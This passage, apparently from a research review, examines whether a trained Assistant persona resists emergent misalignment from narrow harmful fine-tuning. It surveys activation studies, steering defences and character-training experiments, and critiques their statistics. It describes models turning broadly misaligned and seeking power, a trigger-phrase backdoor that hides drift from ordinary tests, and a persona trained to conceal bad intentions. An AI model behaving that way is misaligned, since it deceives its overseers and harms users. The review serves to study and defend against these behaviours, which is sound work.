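The size of the variation differed more clearly. After training on secure code, about two thirds of the unstable answers varied by only one point. After training on insecure code, between half and three quarters varied by two or more, depending on the model. GPT-4o's answers after insecure code ranged over at least four of the five possible points in 109 of the 3,000 pairs, compared with two pairs after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

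These changes do not seem to reflect a general loss of ability. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o could still report numbers from a table without error. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o, with susceptibility rising 88% after training on insecure code and 1% after training on secure code.

Other harmful datasets had weaker effects. In two Qwen models, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports raised susceptibility by only 4 to 16%, and some of these increases were within the margin of error. Training on good medical advice lowered susceptibility. Across the four datasets, susceptibility rose more where alignment fell more (correlations of 0.90 and 0.96), but four points per model are too few to show a trend. Costa and Vicente also used gentler training settings for these datasets,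 so the results are hard to compare with those for insecure code.

Susceptibility is hard to use as a measure of strength because it is unclear whether a high or a low score is better. A model could score low because it keeps its own moral judgments whatever role it plays, or because it plays roles badly. It could score high because it portrays characters with subtlety, or because it gives extreme answers that exaggerate the differences between them. Extreme answers seem the better explanation for the insecure models, since they chose the ends of the scale much more often.

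Neither score measures the Assistant persona directly, because the model is always playing another character. Costa and Vicente used the scores to detect damage after fine-tuning, but did not test whether models that were more robust before fine-tuning became less misaligned.

### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model about its character, as psychologists do with people, is simple but unreliable. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' reported traits do not reliably match their behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning can also change what a model does more than it changes how the model describes itself.

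In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one.

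Yet these last three models also gave harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues asked all the models 350 questions ten times each and counted a question if at least one answer was harmful. The rates were 65% for insecure code, 97% for security advice and 92% for legal advice, compared with 87 to 93% for the models that called themselves misaligned. A preliminary analysis of activations may explain why the models' self-assessments didn't match their behaviour. The directions associated with harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so training could move a model along one and barely along the other.

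A measure of strength would need self-reports from before fine-tuning, and these might still be useful. But the unmodified model rated itself 0.04 on a scale where 1 is fully misaligned. If other well-behaved assistants also score close to zero, self-reports will barely distinguish between them, just as the internalization scale gives committed and very committed people nearly the same score.

### How the measures compare with centrality in people

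The table shows what each measure captures, its closest equivalent in research on people, and a factor other than strength of character that could affect the score.

| Measure | What it captures | Closest human counterpart | What else could affect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position on the Assistant Axis | How the current persona compares with other characters | Centrality of an identity | The latest user message |
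| Depth tests | Whether a trained persona stays recognisable | Staying in character under social pressure | How distinctive the persona's style is |
| Spread of trait preferences | How strongly a model favours some traits over others | Ranking what matters most to oneself | The judging model's idea of each trait |
| Moral robustness | Whether repeated answers in a role agree | Consistency of answers over repeated tests | Fine-tuning of any kind |
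| Moral susceptibility | How far answers differ between roles | None | A tendency to give extreme answers |
| Self-report | How a model describes itself | The moral identity questionnaire | The topic of earlier fine-tuning |

A persona's position on the axis looks most like centrality, but it measures how typical of the Assistant the persona is, not how much morality matters to it. Lu and colleagues found that the default personas most resembled characters such as a generalist or an interpreter, and traits such as calm and methodical. A bland, efficient assistant that would help with any request might score as highly as one with firm principles.

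Self-report is the closest in form to the questionnaires given to people, but those measure how people see themselves, and a model may have no stable self-image behind its answers. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious assistant can call itself malicious because that character would say so. Some researchers instead test whether a model can recognise its own writing, which is harder to fake but measures a different ability.

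There is also little reason to expect the measures to agree. Robustness and susceptibility were largely unrelated across 15 models, and self-assessment diverged from behaviour in half of Weckauff and colleagues' models. Robustness depended strongly on the developer, but the changes in long coding sessions did not. A model could easily rank first on one measure and last on another, so a claim that strong characters resist drift means little unless it specifies the measure.

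Of the measures in the table, the depth tests come closest to measuring resistance, because they put the character under pressure and record how much of it remains. But they apply that pressure through prompts, and a character that resists prompts may not resist training that changes the weights. *Context Awareness* found that training Llama 3.1 8B to be sarcastic made it far more vulnerable to emergent misalignment, even though sarcasm is one of the easiest characters to recognise.

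## What narrow fine-tuning changes inside a model

However we measure strength, it helps to know what happens to the Assistant persona when a model becomes misaligned. The persona could stay intact while the model learns a bad behavior, it could give way to another character, or training could largely bypass it. Researchers investigate this by comparing a model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. In most of these studies the persona shifts, and the characters that displace it seem to have been in the model already.

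### Features that rise and fall

The best-known comparison, on GPT-4o, comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, a fixed direction that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, and each a is that feature's strength at a given word. Nearly all the a's are zero at any one word. The list for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

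Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 44 questions before and after training on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. They then steered the model with each one. The most influential feature responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. The increase in its strength also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones, but this is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be, because the researchers had found the feature using some of the same models.

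Misaligned models differ internally, though. Several of the other influential features concern sarcasm, and these tended to become more active after training on obviously bad advice, such as never to see a doctor. Training on subtly bad advice instead strengthened a feature for understatement.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features that weakened. The feature that weakened most, compared with models trained on good advice, is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it also responds to text in ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Restoring this one feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no incoherent answers. This feature is the one most closely tied to the Assistant persona, so the persona weakened in GPT-4o.

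However, many of the features that could restore good behaviour did little to make the original model misaligned when they were subtracted from it. Weakening the Assistant may therefore not be enough to cause misalignment unless a malicious character takes its place. We can't tell from a study of one model whether models that start out with a stronger assistant feature are harder to corrupt.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same domain, then compared the two to cancel out changes caused by the domain itself. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were stronger in the copy trained on harmful advice,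 while features for refusal, empathy and assistant identity were weaker.

In the Llama model trained on medical advice, strengthening a feature that detects claims about the assistant role cut misaligned answers from 55 of 240 (22.92%) to 4 of 240 (1.67%). But this effect may not depend on the assistant's identity, because strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty worked just as well in one of the Gemma models (27.50% to 1.25%). Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no obvious connection to alignment, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment the feature could cause.

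### Early signs, and how easily the Assistant returns

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were malicious, though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Two models could therefore look equally steady in their behaviour even though one has already begun to drift internally.

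The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so much of the narrow habit seems to have remained after the broader misalignment was nearly gone.

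This suggests that harmful fine-tuning had displaced the Assistant persona without erasing it. But some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. In experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong, repaired models relapsed faster if they had been trained on more harmful data the first time, so a quick recovery does not prove that the harmful training has no lasting effect.

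Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But safety training did help in their reinforcement learning experiments on o3-mini. They suggest that a model's starting character matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, rather than from answers someone else has written as in ordinary fine-tuning. A model with a good character produces fewer bad answers for the training to reward.

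### Characters that were there before

If fine-tuning recruits an existing character, that character should be detectable before fine-tuning. Nadaf found one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing activations for reckless and cautious speakers in four domains, which gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each domain. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score about 0.0008. The model seemed to use much the same structure for a reckless speaker in every domain.

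Nadaf then blocked this structure during harmful fine-tuning. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation at each step is

h ← h − UUᵀh

which removes whatever part of the activations lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. In the opposite test, adding the structure to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

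This is strong evidence that the broad misalignment depended on something the model already had. It is weaker evidence for a practical defence, because the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour, and its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Perhaps a model that can't represent a reckless speaker can't learn to give reckless advice either. The score is also partly circular because it comes from the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes all answers look better will lower it.

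The subspace partly overlapped with the Assistant Axis (an average cosine of 0.565), so blocking it might have reduced misalignment only by interfering with the Assistant persona. But when Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and blocked the rest, misalignment still fell to 0.0%. In this model, at least, misalignment did not have to arise through changes along the Assistant Axis. The main caveat is that all the results come from one 14-billion-weight model and one fine-tuning method. The random subspace was also an imperfect control, because it probably carried less of the model's normal activity.

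Vetter and colleagues offer some evidence on where such characters come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these documents mostly made the models incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material produced misalignment of up to 10.83%, with fairly coherent answers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from the original training text to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one. Alternatively, something about model-written text may explain why the two kinds of training had different effects.

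### Training that goes around the persona

Harmful training doesn't always make a model adopt a malicious character. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code twice, once with a low-rank adapter and once with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Of all answers to unrelated questions, 3.4% were misaligned after the adapter training and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

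The activations differed too. The smallest adapter shifted them slightly toward a direction for the misaligned persona (cosine +0.17), while full fine-tuning shifted them slightly away from it (cosine −0.10). Squaring the cosine gives the share of the movement that lies along that direction, which was about 3% for the adapter and 1% for full fine-tuning. Almost all of the movement was in other directions in both cases, which is a reason to be careful about describing fine-tuning as simply a move from one character to another.

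Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to capacity. An adapter has few numbers to adjust, so shifting the whole character may be the easiest way to make insecure code more probable. Full fine-tuning can adjust enough numbers to learn the coding habit itself and leave the character unchanged. The same persona in the same model, trained on identical data, held under one method and shifted under the other, so its resistance depended on the training method.

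However, full fine-tuning is not generally safe. When the researchers used it to train on bad medical advice, more than a fifth of answers were misaligned. The medical answers are openly harmful and closer to the behavior the test questions elicit, so the habit of giving them may be harder to keep separate from the model's other behavior.

A barrier can fail in a similar way. When Nadaf prevented training from changing certain weights along the reckless-speaker directions, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the barrier. This experiment trained fewer parts of the model than the one that blocked the activations, so the two are not exactly comparable. But training could apparently still produce the malicious character through other changes.

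### Does the most central persona move least?

If a central identity is harder to shift, we might expect the Assistant to move less than the model's other characters do. Preliminary measurements in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models point the other way. Researchers located between 48 and 200 roles in each family of models, including the Assistant and the default persona (the model with no role assigned), before and after narrow fine-tuning. They then measured how far each role had moved along the original Assistant Axis and subtracted the movement of the typical role:

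excess = movement of this role − median movement of all roles

If the typical role moves 2 units away from the Assistant end and the Assistant moves 5, the Assistant's excess is −5 − (−2) = −3. The Assistant and default roles often moved further than the others. In every model family, the models in which these roles had moved furthest relative to the rest also tended to be the most misaligned.

Two of the fine-tuned models served as controls. One stayed aligned and coherent. The other did not become misaligned, but a mismatch in prompt format made it incoherent. The whole set of roles also shifted in the aligned control, so a general shift is a normal effect of narrow fine-tuning and not a sign of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that fine-tuning moved their models back towards an earlier, less aligned state whether or not they became misaligned. How far the Assistant moved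 beyond the general shift is more informative. However, the incoherent control's Assistant Axis turned as far as those of the misaligned models, so a large turn may just mean that something has gone wrong.

Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. With three models, even a perfect match between excess movement and misalignment would arise by chance one time in six. Only the Qwen family had enough models for a statistically significant result.

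Even so, these measurements are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that the most central persona moves least. They do not settle whether centrality gives resistance, because the training examples were the assistant's answers, which bore directly on that persona and only indirectly on roles such as a pirate or a bard. Lu and colleagues had also found the default persona near one end of the main dimension along which roles differ, so it has more room to move in one direction than the other. A fairer test would apply the same training to several models whose Assistant personas differ in centrality.

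### A stable map and a changed position

*Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, finds that harmful fine-tuning leaves a model's representation of personality almost intact. The paper mapped how models represent traits from standard personality tests, such as the Big Five and the Dark Triad, and behaviours such as flattery. The relations between these traits were very similar in aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes.

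This doesn't contradict the findings about the Assistant. A map of a city can stay accurate while someone moves from one district to another. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same shift c to every role vector. The difference between any two roles is then

(rᵢ + c) − (rⱼ + c) = rᵢ − rⱼ

so the map has not changed at all, although the activations have moved. Now suppose that the default persona also moves some distance of its own. With 200 roles there are 19,900 pairs, and only 199 of them, or 1%, include the default persona. A comparison of the whole map before and after training would hardly register the change, yet it is the one that users would notice most.

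A model's character can therefore drift even when the directions that represent traits inside it stay stable. That stability helps with measuring drift, because a direction found before fine-tuning should keep roughly the same meaning afterwards. Aneja and colleagues used directions from the original models to control misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Strengthening directions that distinguish good from malicious traits reduced misalignment to below 3%, and removing them raised it above 40%.

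That second figure is surprising because Nadaf found that removing a subspace for reckless speakers prevented misalignment. One possible explanation is that a model uses the same direction both to represent malice and to avoid it. If so, removing the direction during training would prevent harmful data from strengthening it, while removing it from a model that already behaves badly could eliminate its remaining restraint. But this doesn't fully fit Nadaf's results, because removing the subspace from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by about a third. The two studies removed different directions, and it isn't clear which difference between them explains the conflicting results.

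### What the training examples reveal about the speaker

If fine-tuning moves a model towards the character implied by the examples, examples that reveal more character should move it further. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. Their datasets used the same kinds of questions about health, careers and car maintenance, but the answers in one were incorrect and those in another came from an openly evil assistant.

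Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment on other questions than training on the incorrect ones, which had almost no effect on these smaller models. The incorrect answers came from the same collection that Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-4o. Training on the evil answers also moved the activations further along a direction for evil, though Su and colleagues describe this internal evidence as correlational.

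Unsurprisingly, models trained on thousands of openly malicious answers became more malicious than models trained on incorrect advice. But the models trained on malicious answers scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while those trained on incorrect advice scored worse than before. A large change of character therefore doesn't require general damage to the model. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from data quality, because GPT-5 wrote the malicious answers and the older GPT-4o wrote the incorrect ones.

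Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 evil answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase, and on 500 good answers to the same questions without the phrase. The models' evil scores and their activations along the evil direction stayed near their original levels without the trigger, but rose sharply when it was present. The Assistant persona held in ordinary use and the trigger bypassed it, so testing the models only without the trigger would have shown almost no drift.

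### Preventing the shift, and what it costs

Preventive steering is one way to keep a model's persona in place during fine-tuning. It pushes the model towards evil by adding an evil direction to its activations while it trains, then removing that direction afterwards. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with several others.

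A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the harmful examples become most probable when the model's activity along the evil direction reaches 5. If steering supplies an amount a, the weights have to learn the rest:

w = 5 − a

With a = 5, the weights learn nothing evil, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. With a = −5, the steering pushes away from evil, so the weights have to learn 10 to compensate, and the model is at 10 when the steering stops. Real training has no such fixed target, but Drake and Eberstadt found the predicted backfire. When they steered a model away from the misaligned persona during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions did not raise it, and the result held in three separate training runs.

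Kaczér and colleagues tested the defences on Qwen2.5-7B with four harmful datasets. Preventive steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. The table shows the results for bad medical advice, each from a single training run. The last column matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a defence that blocks the narrow lesson may also block what customers want the model to learn.

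| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Penalty for changing the model's predictions | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Mixing in selected good examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Preventive steering did not interfere with harmless tasks in ordinary fine-tuning, and models learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better with it. But in a reinforcement learning experiment on maths, it stopped the model from improving. Without steering, accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66%. With weak steering it ended at 66.00%, and with strong steering it fell to 38.33%. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and steering it towards evil makes those attempts worse.

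The penalty for changing predictions is the crudest form of resistance, because it keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original regardless of the training data. It prevented most of the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning a kind of algebra in which the symbols for the basic operations had swapped meanings. On the three versions with swapped symbols, accuracy reached 30 to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0 to 1% with the penalty. A model that can't learn anything new would score very well by the definition of resistance used here, so a useful test of character has to check that the model still learns what it should.

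Mixing in good examples avoided this problem best. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more data, choosing ordinary helpful answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. The model learned the bad medical advice as fully as before but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. So a model can learn the narrow habit without the broad change of character, which Nadaf's experiment had left in doubt. These results are measures of behaviour, so they don't show whether the good examples kept the Assistant persona in place or taught the model to confine a bad character to medical questions.

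## Experiments that train a character first and then fine-tune on harmful data

The defences that Kaczér and colleagues compared are all applied during the harmful training. A more direct test of whether a strong character resists drift is to train the character first, then fine-tune on harmful data with no special protection, as a few groups did in 2026. Most of the characters they trained reduced the spread of bad behaviour, but they didn't stop models from learning the specific behaviour the later training taught. None of the experiments rules out that some other kind of extra training would have helped just as much.

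### Eleven characters and a baseline

The closest match to our question is *Context Awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum from March 2026. Giuseppe Birardi and colleagues took the 11 personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained into Qwen 2.5 7B, and added the unmodified model as a baseline. They fine-tuned each of the 12 models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Each resulting model answered eight general questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, 50 times each, which gave 1,200 answers per persona across the three datasets. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers on the usual 100-point alignment scale, and the researchers called a score of 30 or less critically misaligned.

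The baseline gave critically misaligned answers 7.0% of the time, and every character-trained model did so less often. The humorous persona had the lowest rate, at 4.4%, followed by the sycophantic one at 4.8%. Even a persona that Maiya and colleagues had trained to be malicious had a lower rate than the baseline, at 6.0%. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on insecure code, but left those results out of these totals because it barely affected any of the models.

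The results on Llama 3.1 8B were much more extreme. The good and loving personas gave no critically misaligned answers in 1,200 attempts each, and none of their answers scored below 50. The sarcastic persona gave critically misaligned answers 17.2% of the time. Its average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for the Llama baseline, although on Qwen it had done better than the baseline.

The researchers give conflicting accounts of how they trained and tested the models. In their overview, they say they trained every model on insecure code and then tested it on questions about finance, medicine and sport. In their detailed specifications, they say they trained on each harmful dataset separately and always asked the same eight general questions. The second account is probably correct, because they also warn that one of the eight questions, about making money quickly, resembles the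 financial training data. The breakdown by topic therefore probably shows how the personas responded to different harmful training, not to different test questions. On Qwen, for example, the mathematical persona had a rate of 0.8% for extreme sports (baseline 3.5%) but 5.2% for risky finance (baseline 4.5%).

### How much of the difference could be chance

A standard way to compare two rates is to divide the difference by its standard error:

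z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the rate in both groups combined. For the baseline and the humorous persona, this gives

z ≈ .026 / .0095 ≈ 2.7

If the two models were equally misaligned, z would be above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. The table also includes two of the four constitutions that the researchers wrote themselves to protect against emergent misalignment. They tested these on far fewer answers.

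| Qwen model | Critically misaligned | Answers | z against baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 7.0% | 1,200 | – |
| Humorous | 4.4% | 1,200 | 2.7 |
| Sycophantic | 4.8% | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| Deliberately misaligned | 6.0% | 1,200 | 1.0 |
| Best custom constitution | 3.8% | about 240 | 1.9 |
| Custom constitution on metacommunication alone | 7.9% | about 240 | −0.5 |

The humorous persona's result is weaker evidence than it looks because it was the best of 11, and a strict correction for 11 comparisons would require a z of about 2.8. The best custom constitution doesn't reach the usual significance threshold even without a correction, and its rate doesn't differ significantly from the humorous persona's (z of about 0.5).

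The formula also assumes that all 1,200 answers are independent, but they were answers to only eight questions. We learn less about a model's general character from 50 answers to one question than from answers to 50 questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B's rate of misalignment after training on wrong career advice varied widely across 44 questions, and the highest rates were mostly on questions about safety and harm.

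To see how much this could matter, suppose that answers to the same question have a correlation of just .02. Each model answered each question 150 times, so the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + 149 × .02) ≈ 2.0

and z for the humorous persona falls from 2.7 to about 1.4. This probably overstates the problem, because both models answered the same eight questions and some of the variation between questions cancels out. The true figure should be somewhere in between.

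Errors by the judging model could also matter, because the gap between the humorous persona and the baseline is about 31 answers out of 1,200. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that many answers classified as misaligned didn't seem misaligned when researchers read them. Birardi and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of persona and dataset. A single run can mislead, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models showed significant emergent misalignment with one random seed but not with another.

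The average alignment scores are more convincing than the rates of critical misalignment. All 11 character-trained Qwen models averaged between 84.6 and 85.8, while the baseline averaged 80.0. The 11 models were trained separately but scored within 1.2 points of one another, so random variation between runs seems small and is unlikely to explain a gap of around five points. The character-trained models probably responded differently from the baseline, at least on these eight questions.

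### Whether strength or content did the work

It hardly mattered which character a Qwen model had. Birardi and colleagues concluded that any stable character, morally good or not, protects a model.

Their most striking example is the misaligned persona, whose constitution includes taking quiet pleasure in causing harm and preferring subtle influence to open hostility. But a rate of 6.0% is too close to 7.0% to show that this persona protected the model. The test may also have failed to detect its malice. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the persona averaged an alignment score of 98.1 on 80 answers, although character training had cut its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 35.6%. Birardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to hide its bad intentions can score well both before and after harmful fine-tuning without being safe.

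A bigger gap is that the experiment didn't control for extra training. Each persona was an adapter, which the researchers froze before training a second adapter on the harmful data. The baseline had only the second adapter. A reader of the post suggested that any additional fine-tuning might make a model harder to change afterwards, whether or not it taught a character. Birardi agreed that this was plausible and listed several controls, including a neutral constitution, with traits such as answering questions when asked, and an adapter trained on varied ordinary data. If models with these adapters also averaged about 85, the protection would have little to do with character.

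However, extra training can't explain the Llama results. The good, loving and sarcastic personas all went through the same procedure, but one had a rate of 17.2% and the other two had a rate of zero. If the answers were independent, a true rate above about 0.25% would be unlikely to produce zero cases in 1,200 answers. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, so the content of the character seems to have mattered a great deal on Llama.

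Obviously bad advice strengthened sarcasm features in GPT-4o, so a sarcastic model may already partly resemble the character that such advice implies. A reader proposed testing this with obvious and subtle versions of the same bad advice. If so, the sarcastic persona should be more vulnerable to the obvious version, and the covertly malicious persona to the subtle one.

This still does not explain why sarcasm did no harm on Qwen. Birardi looked at the worst answers and found that Llama's had become stereotyped sneering, whereas Qwen's were often not sarcastic and expressed authoritarian views or a desire for power. Some of Llama's low scores may therefore reflect the persona's usual manner. To measure drift, we would need to subtract the score each persona had before the harmful fine-tuning.

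Character training may also only delay misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. In the runs that produced emergent misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before it appeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment was absent at step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply. If a trained character only postpones the onset, a comparison after a fixed amount of training could measure the baseline just after its onset and the character-trained models just before theirs. Longer training would show whether the gap lasts.

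Character training may also change a model less deeply than harmful fine-tuning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared the two using the same number of examples and the same settings. The character data were answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The researchers measured how far each shifted a model's internal representation of what is true. With 7,049 examples, the shift in Llama was 0.17 after character training and 0.44 after harmful fine-tuning. Qwen barely shifted after character training. These results come from only one character, but they suggest that a developer may need considerably more character training than an attacker needs harmful data.

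Finally, a model that answers the standard questions well may still be unsafe in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues uncovered hidden misalignment by asking questions worded to resemble the training data, but nobody has reported testing the character-trained models this way.

### A biased measure of internal change

Birardi and colleagues also looked for resistance in the models' activations. They defined a misalignment direction as the change in the baseline's average activations from before to after harmful fine-tuning, and tracked how far models moved along it during training. The baseline moved quickly and then levelled off, while the model with the good persona moved more slowly and levelled off much lower in all 28 layers.

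This comparison favours the result they found. If Δ is a model's total movement and u is the direction of the baseline's movement, scaled to length 1, a model's score is

⟨Δ, u⟩ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the model's movement and the baseline's. For the baseline itself the angle is zero, so all of its movement counts. Suppose the baseline moves 10 units and the character-trained model also moves 10 units, but at an angle of 60 degrees. The baseline scores 10 and the other model scores 5, although they moved equally far. If the researchers had defined the direction by the character-trained model's movement instead, the scores would have been the other way round.

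The baseline also moves for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as learning the topic, length and tone of the training answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that such surface features had a large influence. Models appeared to recover quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. Internal changes that earlier work had treated as signs of misalignment also didn't consistently match the models' behavior.

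A fairer direction would not depend on how any of the compared models moved. Nadaf's contrast between reckless and cautious speakers would be a good starting point, because it comes from a model that has not yet had any harmful training. Researchers could build such a direction, d, in each starting model and check by steering that it has a similar effect on behaviour in all of them. Then, as Vetter and colleagues did, they could train one copy of each model on bad medical advice and another on good advice, and measure

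drift = ⟨h_bad − h_good, d⟩

where h_bad and h_good are the average activations of the two copies on the same text. Repeating the measurement with random directions would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

Another of Nadaf's results could help explain any remaining difference. The first update on insecure code pushed the model towards broadly misaligned answers more strongly than the first update on the educational version, and the size of this push predicted how far the model would move over up to 375 steps. If character training works by making harmful examples weaker evidence about the Assistant, the first push should be smaller in character-trained models. If it only gives the good character a head start, the first push could be just as large, but training could take longer to change the model's answers.

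### Telling different kinds of message apart

Birardi and colleagues don't think a stronger identity is the main reason for the protection. Their explanation draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who argued that people constantly have to work out what kind of message they are receiving. A theater audience doesn't call the police when Hamlet talks about suicide, because the stage and curtain show that it is a play. A language model gets everything as text, so the content and the clues about how to interpret it arrive together. In their view, emergent misalignment happens when a model treats a narrow set of training examples as a message about who it should be.

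They suggest that character training teaches a model to make such distinctions. Each trait in a constitution comes with questions about varied situations, so a model learning to be direct has to be direct in different ways about a job rejection and a bereavement. This could explain why characters as different as the humorous and mathematical ones gave Qwen similar protection.

The identity explanation is that character training makes the model's persona harder to displace. This fits Su and colleagues' view that character is a hidden variable behind emergent misalignment, though not the only one. It also fits *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade and Zhou, 2026), which describes emergent misalignment as a good character becoming unstable rather than the model adopting a coherent bad one. A commenter on the post proposed a simple version, in which character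 training hardens a persona, so bringing out a different one takes more training steps.

The custom constitutions made it possible to compare the two explanations. One contained only metacommunicative traits, such as keeping training examples, user requests and stable values apart. If that skill provides the protection, this constitution should have worked well. But models trained on it gave critically misaligned answers slightly more often than the baseline overall (7.9% compared with 7.0%), and about 16% of the time after training on bad medical advice, compared with 13.0%. The researchers still describe this constitution as better than the baseline, because the models' average alignment score was higher (83.6 compared with 80.0).

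Neither difference in the rates is statistically significant, so the constitution probably didn't make the model worse. But the results provide little support for the theory that inspired it. The best custom constitution combined metacommunicative traits with the good persona's traits, which suggests that good content helped. This is uncertain, because each of these models gave only about 80 answers per dataset, so a single answer changes the rate by 1.25 percentage points.

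Birardi later pointed out that the constitution for the humorous persona, the most protective of the original 11, includes adapting jokes to the context and balancing them with sensitivity. This is a reasonable explanation, but it came after the results, and nearly any constitution contains something about responding to the situation. Birardi also suggested a better test, keeping a trait the same and varying the range of situations used to teach it. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models lost safe behaviour more slowly if they had learned it from more diverse answers, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

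The two explanations may overlap. In the same discussion, Birardi described the working hypothesis that character training stabilizes an "identity anchor", or at least a robust tendency to behave in certain ways. A model may be able to distinguish a training example from a statement about itself because it has a stable picture of itself.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the harmful data instead of the model. After each piece of bad advice, they added a turn in which the user asked the assistant to reflect on whether its response had been appropriate, and the original, uncorrupted model wrote the reflection. On the financial data, the baseline's average alignment score settled at around 50 without reflections and 75 to 80 with them. The model with the good persona stayed at 85 to 90 without reflections.

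So changing what the examples imply about the assistant can help a model that has had no character training. However, the reflections also made a good part of the training text sensible writing by a well-behaved model, which might explain some of the benefit. Kaczér and colleagues got strong protection just by mixing in ordinary helpful answers. A control that replaced the reflections with harmless text of the same length would show whether self-assessment adds any protection.

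The numbers are also hard to reconcile with those from the main experiment. The researchers reported a gap of 4 to 9 points between the baseline and the personas on the financial data in that experiment, but here the baseline is some 35 to 40 points behind the good persona. The two experiments must have differed in how they trained the models or measured the results, so these scores are a poor basis for comparing reflection with character training.

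### A test on OpenAI's models

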